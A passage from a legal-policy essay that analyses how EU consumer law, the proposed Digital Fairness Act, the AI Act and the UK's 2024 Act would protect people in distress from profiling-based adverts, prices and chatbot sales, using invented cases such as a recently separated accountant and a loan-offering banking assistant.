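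Companion chatbots also show how high the threshold for the ban is. The Commission says the ban could cover an app that makes its users emotionally dependent and so may contribute to suicidal behaviour. Its example of a permitted app also imitates a human and keeps users engaged, but is not likely to cause serious harm or an unhealthy attachment. The clinging farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people for at most 82 extra seconds, so a single message would fall far short of the threshold.

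A provider is not responsible for harm that it could not reasonably foresee or control. The guidelines give the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the provider does not know about. A company would have difficulty using this defence if its software had inferred such an event and used it to sell something.

### Misfortune in the Digital Fairness Act

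The DFA would apply to ordinary unfair selling, with no requirement of significant harm. According to the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the Commission's president had asked the responsible commissioner to tackle, among other things, online profiling that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities for commercial purposes, and unfair digital practices particularly affect vulnerable consumers. The proposed articles address vulnerable consumers in several ways.

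| Article | Whom it would protect | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 5(3) | People who are vulnerable through disability, age, credulity or a grave misfortune | Change the viewpoint from which authorities judge a practice |
| 10 | Every consumer | Ban deceptive and manipulative interfaces |
| 12 | Minors, and anyone whose sensitive data the trader uses | Ban adverts targeted by profiling |
| 13 | Minors and vulnerable consumers | Ban harmful prices based on profiling |
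| 17 | Every user | Regulate addictive features, mostly through off switches |

Article 5(3) would keep age and credulity from the UCPD, replace infirmity with disability, and add any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes, the drafters borrowed that phrase from the rule on aggressive selling in Article 9(c) of the UCPD.

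The phrase would have a wider effect in its new place. Under Article 9(c), a misfortune matters only if the trader also used some kind of pressure. Under Article 5(3), the phrase would determine whose reaction a court considers, including when the complaint is that a trader misled people or fell short of professional diligence. This would help the accountant, whose chatbot was polite and put no pressure on her.

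Sibony and colleagues welcome this as a clarification that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances and does not depend on categories. Ondrejová would presumably call it a change in the law, since she thinks the UCPD's list is closed. Her objection that guidance cannot amend a directive would not apply once Parliament and the Council had adopted a new text.

Sibony and colleagues praise the proposed article slightly too generously, because it keeps the old categories and adds circumstances only if they are grave enough to impair judgement. Bereavement would qualify, and a marital separation quite possibly would, but ordinary tiredness would not.

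The condition also leaves out people who are thinking clearly but have no good alternative. For example, a taxi app might detect that a man's battery is at 3% and double his fare. He knows the fare is a bad deal but pays because he wants to get home. The student who needs a car by Monday would be in the same position if she were buying from a dealer. Nothing has impaired their judgement, so Article 5(3) would probably not help either of them. The UK's 2024 Act refers simply to "the circumstances they are in", which could include both.

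It is also unclear how much the change would help people whom software targets individually. The memorandum says the proposal carries over the substance of the UCPD's general clause. If that includes the requirement of a clearly identifiable group, a court would still have to treat newly separated people as a group before it could judge the practice from the accountant's point of view.

### Interfaces and the decision to stay

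Article 10 would apply whoever the consumer is. It would prohibit traders from designing, organising or running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Digital Services Act (DSA) already contains similar wording. But the DSA's rule applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that the UCPD or data protection law already covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including a small coaching company.

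A new part of the blacklist would name ten deceptive designs as always unfair, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, considers the list one of the most promising parts of the proposal. Existing law often prohibits these designs already, but regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments, and the designs have spread anyway.

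None of the three listed examples fits the accountant's sale, so an authority would have to use the general prohibition. It could argue that the company operated its chatbot in a manipulative way by bringing newly separated people to it after midnight. The proposal's word "operating" gives that argument some support. The company could reply that its chatbot treated everyone alike, and that the choice of audience happened on the advertising platform, another company's interface. The outcome would depend on whether an interface includes the way people reach it.

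According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 3(3) of the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. A companion app that makes a user feel guilty about leaving could therefore distort such a decision even if the user never buys anything. Unlike the AI Act, the proposal would not require proof of significant harm.

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to provide a way to switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves users to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Yet 58% of the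 people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted users to opt in. People who answer consultations are not typical of the public, but the figure weakens the argument about consumer experience.

This criticism is particularly strong for people in difficult circumstances. An off switch works for someone who notices the problem and has the energy to look through the settings, but a lonely person late at night may not notice, or may not have the energy. Domínguez de Olazábal also expects people to become as frustrated with the new controls as they are with cookie banners, and fears that this frustration will be used to argue for weakening the law. In this view, the proposal needs to make clear that an off switch is no defence if the feature is itself manipulative.

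### Adverts aimed at a bad moment

Article 12 would prohibit adverts targeted by profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the trader uses the special categories of data in EU data protection law, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 would mainly extend to other traders rules similar to those the DSA already imposes on online platforms, which would remain under the DSA.

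A recent separation is not one of the special categories. If the software had labelled the accountant as probably depressed, the company would have been using data about her health, and Article 12 would apply. It apparently would not apply to the label "recently divorced", even though that label could have singled her out on the same night for the same reason.

Article 12 leaves out the wider ban on adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, although the ban was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes. The Commission had seemed likely to go further, since its 2025 consultation listed adverts that exploit personal problems as a concern.

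The Centre for Information Policy Leadership had objected that rules based on categories such as age or health status would duplicate existing law, yet Article 12 uses almost the same categories. The wider ban would have overlapped less with existing law, because the Digital Services Act's rules on minors and sensitive data do not cover adverts that target people because of a divorce or unpaid bills.

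The accountant could still rely on the general test, applied from the point of view that Article 5(3) sets. But an authority would have to prove every part of that test. A specific ban would have been much easier to use, because Article 5(4)(c) would make any breach of the DFA's new chapter on digital fairness unfair in itself.

Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A missed opportunity"), an opinion piece for the German news site netzpolitik.org, criticises the Commission for leaving alone what he considers the real problem, which is that the online advertising industry tracks people and trades their data. His examples of the industry's categories include "Moms who shop like crazy" and gambling addiction. He also cites a 570-page study that the Commission ordered, which describes how existing digital law is failing to control the industry. He wants a separate law on digital advertising.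 If a company could not track the accountant's searches across ten days, it could not infer her separation from them, and nobody would need to decide whether a separation is grave. But he does not say how such a law would treat advertising based on what people tell a chatbot, which requires no tracking on other websites.

### Prices for people in trouble

Article 13 is the only new digital rule in the table that explicitly refers to vulnerable adults. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would stop traders from using profiles to set individual prices that are likely to harm a customer, if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is vulnerable or under age. If "vulnerable" has the same meaning as in Article 5(3), the rule would cover an airline that recognised from a customer's searches that he was bereaved and charged him more for a flight to the funeral. It would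 not cover a fare that rose for everyone because the plane was nearly full.

The threshold of reasonable certainty suits cases where a trader has been told something, as when a customer asks an airline for a bereavement fare. It is a poor fit for traders who use software to infer customers' circumstances, because they can profit from guesses that fall short of it. Suppose a travel site adds €60 to the fare of each of 10,000 customers whom its software labels as bereaved, and 70% of the labels are correct. The site takes an extra €420,000 from 7,000 bereaved people. Yet it can argue that there was a 30% chance that any one customer was not bereaved, and a court might well accept that 70% is not reasonable certainty.

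Targeting can therefore be profitable without the level of knowledge that Article 13 requires. The owner of a more accurate system would face greater legal risk than the owner of a cruder one that exploited nearly as many people.

Articles 12 and 13 already spare traders from collecting extra data about who is vulnerable, so they resolve CCIA's privacy complaint without the threshold. The threshold also protects companies that have already inferred who is vulnerable and are using that inference.

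Some unfair prices might also breach the AI Act. The European Commission mentions AI systems that charge people on lower incomes more for the same insurance, and says this can be a significant financial burden for them. Under Article 5(1)(b), an authority would have to show that burden but would not have to show that the insurer was reasonably certain about any particular customer.

### Minors, enforcement and the next steps

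The proposed DFA is much more specific about children than about adults in difficulty. Influencers could not directly urge minors to buy things or to pester their parents for them. In games aimed at minors or known to be used by them, virtual currencies would be off by default for minors until a parent approved. BEUC had wanted a ban on virtual currencies bought with real money, for players of any age. Under the proposal, adults would see what an item costs in real money. The rules for minors depend on knowing who is a minor, which the Commission has mostly left to another proposal, the EU KIDS Act.

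The DFA could improve the enforcement of the rules more than the rules themselves. The UCPD is a directive, which each member state has to write into its own law, while the DFA would be a regulation and apply directly. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the main reason for the change, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission could then investigate widespread infringements across the EU itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A company that sold to newly separated people in 20 countries might face one investigator with access to all its records, instead of 20 authorities that each saw a few complaints.

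The Commission estimates that its proposals would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of the time they lose, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. The Commission is assessing its own plan, so the figure is best treated as rough. BEUC announced its support the day before publication and urged Parliament and the Council to hold to the proposal's objective.

Neither institution had taken a position when the Commission published the text on 11 November 2026. They may restore the wider ban on adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, or they may weaken the proposed protections. The rules would not apply until 12 months after the final law enters into force, so someone who buys a "fresh start" course in the spring of 2027 will still have to rely on the UCPD and the AI Act.

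## Can a circumstances test work in practice?

Suppose a judge accepts that the accountant was vulnerable at 12.40 that night because of her separation. The coaching company can still argue that it knew nothing about her marriage, that it could have found out only by spying on her, and that nobody can show why its software chose her. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership expects such a test to be difficult to apply, because vulnerability is subjective and changes over time.

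### What the seller has to know

Jakubek (2026), in *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, points out that every website inevitably steers its users to some degree. Sellers cannot comply by avoiding influence altogether, so they need a rule that makes clear in advance when influence becomes unlawful.

EU law, the UK's 2024 Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) use three standards of knowledge between them. The table applies each standard to two versions of the coaching company. One uses software that labels customers "recently separated", and 70% of those labels are correct. The other uses software that only predicts who will buy.

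| Standard | Where it applies | What the seller must know | Software with a label | Software that only predicts sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual awareness | UCPD, Article 9(c) | This customer has suffered a grave misfortune | Disputed | Not met |
| Reasonable certainty | DFA, Article 13 | This customer is a minor or vulnerable | Probably not met | Not met |
| Reasonable foreseeability | UCPD, Article 5(3); UK Act, section 247 | Such people are likely to be vulnerable to the practice | Met | Probably met for this course |

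Foreseeability is much easier to prove than awareness or certainty because it concerns a kind of customer rather than a particular one. A lender that advertises to 10,000 people can foresee that some of them are desperate without knowing which ones. Foreseeability is also the only one of these standards that a company cannot avoid by keeping its staff away from customer data.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) already uses "reasonable certainty" as the threshold for adverts to minors on online platforms, and CERRE recommended the same threshold for other online traders. The threshold suits age fairly well, because a date of birth is a fixed fact that a trader can check. It is harder to apply to temporary distress, because people don't carry documents that prove it.

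There is a strong argument that a company cannot deny knowing about someone's separation if its software targeted her because of it. The company installed the software, spent money based on its output and kept the profit. If an employee had read the accountant's searches and sent her the advert, the company could hardly claim that only the employee knew.

The company might argue that the label is only a guess, wrong 30% of the time in this example, but that is a weak defence because it thought the guess good enough to spend its advertising budget on. Its defence is stronger if the label existed only in the advertising platform's records, although an advertiser that picked "recently divorced" from a menu still knew whom it was trying to reach.

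Some companies infer distress for good reasons, as OpenAI does to keep adverts out of conversations about grief. A sensible rule would therefore treat a company as knowing only the inferences it uses to sell, not everything its systems have inferred. The UCPD does not settle whether an inference counts as awareness, but legislators could add such a rule in a sentence.

Article 29 of the proposed DFA might also help. According to Sibony and colleagues, it would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness. If a company had its software cap every confidence score at 60% so that no customer ever counted as vulnerable "with reasonable certainty", an authority could argue that the cap breached Article 29, though a company that never calculated a score would be harder to catch.

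### When nobody names the state

The argument from the company's own label fails if there is no label. Strümke and colleagues warned that a system can exploit a vulnerability without naming it. In the accountant's case, a system told to maximise sales may produce only a number, such as a 6% chance of a purchase, without recording that the accountant is separated.

If the standard were awareness or certainty, the company would not be responsible, since no one had identified her state and no record showed it. Foreseeability works better here, because a company selling a "fresh start" should have expected its system to find people whose lives had just fallen apart.

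The same system might be used to sell sofas. Strümke and colleagues list shopping as one way people may compensate for feeling sad, so the software could learn to advertise sofas to sad people late at night. No sensible manager would predict that before the launch, and it would be unfair to blame the company on the first day. After six months, though, the company has sales records it could check. If reasonable foresight includes whatever a reasonable check would have revealed, the sofa company is in the same position as the seller of the memory-training app who has had a dozen calls from customers' daughters.

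That reading would create a duty to test. The duty should fall mainly on whoever runs the software, because a small shop that rents it cannot inspect how it works.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership would prefer to prohibit specific conduct, including personalisation that is deceptive or that "intentionally" bypasses what the user wants. The word "intentionally" would exclude the coaching and sofa companies in these examples, because neither intended anything beyond selling more.

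### Finding people in order to protect them

If the law required companies to treat people in distress differently, companies might have to look for them. In an invented example, 500 of a shopping platform's 10,000 users are in distress one evening. The platform's detector correctly classifies 90% of the users in distress and 90% of the others.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
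| Flagged | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 1,400 flagged users, or 32%, are in distress. The detector wrongly flags one in ten users who are not in distress, and there are so many of these users that the false flags outnumber the correct ones.

Whether that matters depends on what the platform does next. If it only withholds adverts for expensive courses that evening, the mistake does little harm, since 950 people miss an advert they did not need and 50 people in distress still see it. If the platform instead refused to sell to flagged users, or put a note on their accounts, it would be treating 950 competent adults as unable to look after themselves.

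Distress also comes and goes, so the platform would have to run the detector every evening, analysing the behaviour of all 10,000 people each time. If its errors were independent from one evening to the next, it would wrongly flag about 96% of untroubled users at least once in a month.

A seller with bad intentions could use the same detector to aim an overpriced product at the 1,400 flagged users, reaching nine-tenths of the people in distress while paying for only 14% of the audience. A flagged user would be more than six times as likely to be in distress as a user picked at random. But that likelihood would still be only 32%, so the seller would be far from reasonably certain about any one of them. To be 95% sure, it would need a detector that still caught 450 of the 500 people in distress but wrongly flagged only about one in 400 of the other users. Existing methods are unlikely to recognise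 passing emotions that accurately.

Data protection law also restricts this kind of detection. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing the special categories of data, with narrow exceptions. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership notes that the Court of Justice has extended the prohibition to data from which someone could infer a sensitive characteristic with sufficient likelihood. The case it cites concerned public declarations of interests in Lithuania, where a partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a score that predicts depression from late-night scrolling is probably health data, even if no doctor was involved.

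A platform that wanted to detect depression to protect its users would therefore need one of the exceptions, such as explicit consent. Only the regulation's ordinary rules would apply if it inferred that a user had separated from a partner.

### Duties that need no detection

Companies can protect people in distress without identifying them, which is the best reply to the privacy objection. EU law already does this by letting people withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The accountant probably had that right but did not use it, and it had expired by May, when she could no longer understand why she had signed up. Distress can easily last longer than 14 days, so legislators who wanted to help people like her could start by lengthening the period for expensive purchases.

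Legislators could also require every trader to impose an overnight wait before a customer can take on, for example, more than €500 of debt online. After *Compass Banca*, authorities cannot use the UCPD to impose such a wait on every trader. In the shopping platform example, the wait would cover all 500 people in distress, including the 50 whom the detector missed, and would delay the other 9,500 by a night on the few occasions when they borrowed.

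Other proposals would keep sellers from using the data. *A fair digital future at risk*, a submission by the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), proposes requiring explicit consent for tracking, personalised prices and features that use algorithms to hold people's attention. Someone who did nothing would then be protected. But companies could turn consent into an "obstacle course", as Domínguez de Olazábal says they did with cookies.

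Delays and confirmation steps have limits too. Rossi and colleagues consider them useful in particular settings but doubt that anyone could build them into the huge number of decisions people make online every day. They also don't help against tricks that work whatever the user clicks, such as a website installing cookies after the user has refused them. And a uniform protection may be too weak for those who need the most help. For example, a man with dementia might confirm a loan in the morning for the same reasons he accepted it the night before.

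Rules of this kind provide much of the protection without any definition of vulnerability. But a company can comply with all of them and still target a person with an unfair offer when they are struggling most, and somebody then has to prove that it did.

### Who can show why she saw the advert

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership cites a Commission evaluation of consumer law in which 37% of consumers had the impression that a company knew about their vulnerabilities and used them commercially. The Centre stresses the word "impression", but consumers can hardly offer anything firmer, since the companies hold the evidence.

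Existing disclosure duties do not go far enough to help them. Traders must tell consumers when an automated system has personalised a price, but according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, they do not have to disclose the criteria. The DSA requires online platforms to tell users the main parameters behind an advert. An answer such as "women aged 35 to 50 interested in wellbeing" might be accurate and still leave the accountant unaware that her search for a family lawyer played a part.

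**Logs.** A useful record would contain the advert or conversation, the time, the price, the customer data the system used, and the other versions the company was testing. A judge could then establish what the accountant saw. The log might not explain the system's choice, though, because the entry for her may be only the 6% score. It is also an intimate record. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership warns that requiring companies to prove they never used vulnerability may discourage them from adopting technologies that keep personal data out of their own reach. Deleting logs on a fixed date and letting only investigators see them would reduce the privacy risk, but a customer who complained late might find that her log had gone.

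Strümke and colleagues propose that auditors check whether a model's data contain enough information to reveal a given vulnerability, whether the model treats people with that vulnerability differently, and whether it has formed an internal representation of the vulnerability. The last check is technically the hardest, because many of the models are too complex for anyone to interpret directly. Different treatment is easier to detect, because an auditor can compare the model's inputs with its outputs.

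An authority could do some of this without the company's help. Suppose inspectors create 3,000 test profiles. A third search for flats and family lawyers, a third for flats only, and a third for neither. If the coaching advert reaches 9% of the profiles that search for both and 1% of each of the other groups, the lawyer searches evidently make a difference. Test profiles have no real history, though, and an advertising platform may recognise them as fake. An auditor with access to the company's system could do better by deleting the lawyer searches from the accountant's record and checking whether the system still chose her.

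The company may also have run the most informative experiment itself. Advertisers often withhold an advert from a random group to measure how many extra sales it produces. If the records showed that the midnight advert hardly affected most people but tripled sales among those who had been searching for lawyers, an authority would have good evidence that the practice changed that group's decisions. The authority would still have to argue that the change was a distortion, because a harmless advert, such as one for moving boxes, might produce the same figures.

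Auditors can test only for vulnerabilities they have thought of. Strümke and colleagues say that legislators would have to draw up the full list and national agencies would have to keep it up to date. Enforcement would therefore bring back the list that the situational approach was meant to replace. The list does less harm at this stage, because an agency can add an item in a week and a court can still consider a circumstance that is missing from it. But an authority will rarely discover that a weakness has been exploited if nobody tested for it.

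EDRi and BEUC both want the burden of proof to shift to the trader once there are signs of manipulation. Article 12 of the UCPD contains a narrower rule, under which a court or authority can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. Legislators could extend this rule to how traders choose their customers. If the coaching company then had no records of why its advert went mostly to newly separated people, the court could assume that the system had selected them because of their separation.

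Without the assumption, a company with no logs would be safer than one that kept them. DIGITALEUROPE's complaint about over-compliance is weaker here, because most of the extra work would be record-keeping. This is a modest cost for an advertising platform but a real one for a small trader, who should be able to satisfy the rule by naming the platform that made the choice.

DIGITALEUROPE also argues that the EU's problem is uneven enforcement, not a lack of rules. This partly supports the case for better evidence and for the Commission's plan to enforce the rules itself. The plan would also require companies from outside the EU to appoint a legal representative there to cooperate with authorities, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

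These methods suit regulators better than buyers. A pattern across a million adverts can justify an order to stop a campaign, but it shows only that the campaign probably changed the accountant's decision. If she wants her €1,900 back, a court has to decide whether that probability is sufficient proof.

### One loan offer, three borrowers

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of test. An AI assistant in a banking app offers three users a €2,000 loan, with €2,660 to be repaid over two years. None of them had asked about credit. The terms are accurate and easy to find, and the assistant does not hurry anyone. The lender's system chose these users because it predicted they would accept.

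The first is a 15-year-old who registered as a 19-year-old. The second is a 78-year-old man with dementia who does not understand the loan and has asked the assistant the same question four times in ten minutes. The third is a 38-year-old woman who separated from her partner three weeks ago and has asked the assistant how to divide a joint account. The table shows whether each test would recognise their situation if all these laws applied in one place. It leaves out credit law, which has its own checks on whether a borrower can repay.

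| Test | 15-year-old | Man with dementia | Recently separated woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| English contract law on capacity | Can escape the loan | Can escape it if the lender knew, or perhaps ought to have known, that he did not understand | Bound |
| UCPD, Article 5(3) | Yes, age | Yes, infirmity | Disputed |
| UCPD, Article 9(c) | No, because there was no pressure | No, because there was no pressure | No, because there was no pressure |
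| UK Act of 2024, section 247 | Yes, age | Yes, health | Probably, circumstances |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Yes, age | Yes, disability | Probably not |
| DFA, Article 5(3) | Yes, age | Yes, disability | Yes, if the separation is grave enough to impair her judgement |
| DFA, Article 12 | Only if the lender is reasonably certain he is a minor | Only if the lender used data about his health | No |
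| Zard's layers | Three | Three | Three |

A "yes" does not make the offer unlawful. Under Article 5(3) and section 247, it only changes the viewpoint from which a court judges the offer. Under the AI Act, an authority would still have to show exploitation and significant harm.

The 15-year-old does best, but the effect of his false age depends on the test. The lender's honest belief that he was an adult makes no difference in contract law, but it could be decisive under Article 12 unless his questions about homework had made the lender reasonably certain that he was a child.

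The assistant may be an advantage for the man with dementia. In a bank branch, nobody would have written down that he asked the same question four times. The app has a transcript with the time of each message, and a judge could use it to decide that the lender ought to have known he was vulnerable. This assumes that the lender has kept the transcript and that the man's family knows to ask for it.

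The woman's position changes most from row to row. Zard's framework puts her at the same level as the other two because it counts her separation as one layer, as it does age or dementia. This is the problem of unweighted layers again. She can read the terms, compare them with another bank's and cancel the next day, while the man will not remember the loan.

Her case would be different if the lender's records showed that somebody had told the system to find customers who had recently asked about dividing a joint account. The lender would then have aimed the offer at a group, and under Article 5(2)(b) of the UCPD a court would consider how the average member of that group would react. The court would not have to decide whether separation counts as an infirmity, or whether the list in Article 5(3) is closed. Good evidence of how a seller chose its customers can therefore make the definition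 of vulnerability much less important.

A rule that AI assistants may not bring up credit unless the user does would have prevented all three offers without the lender needing to know anything about the people concerned. The rule would not help them if they asked for a loan themselves. The lender would then normally have to check their identity before paying out, which should reveal that one of them is 15, but the other two would pass the check.
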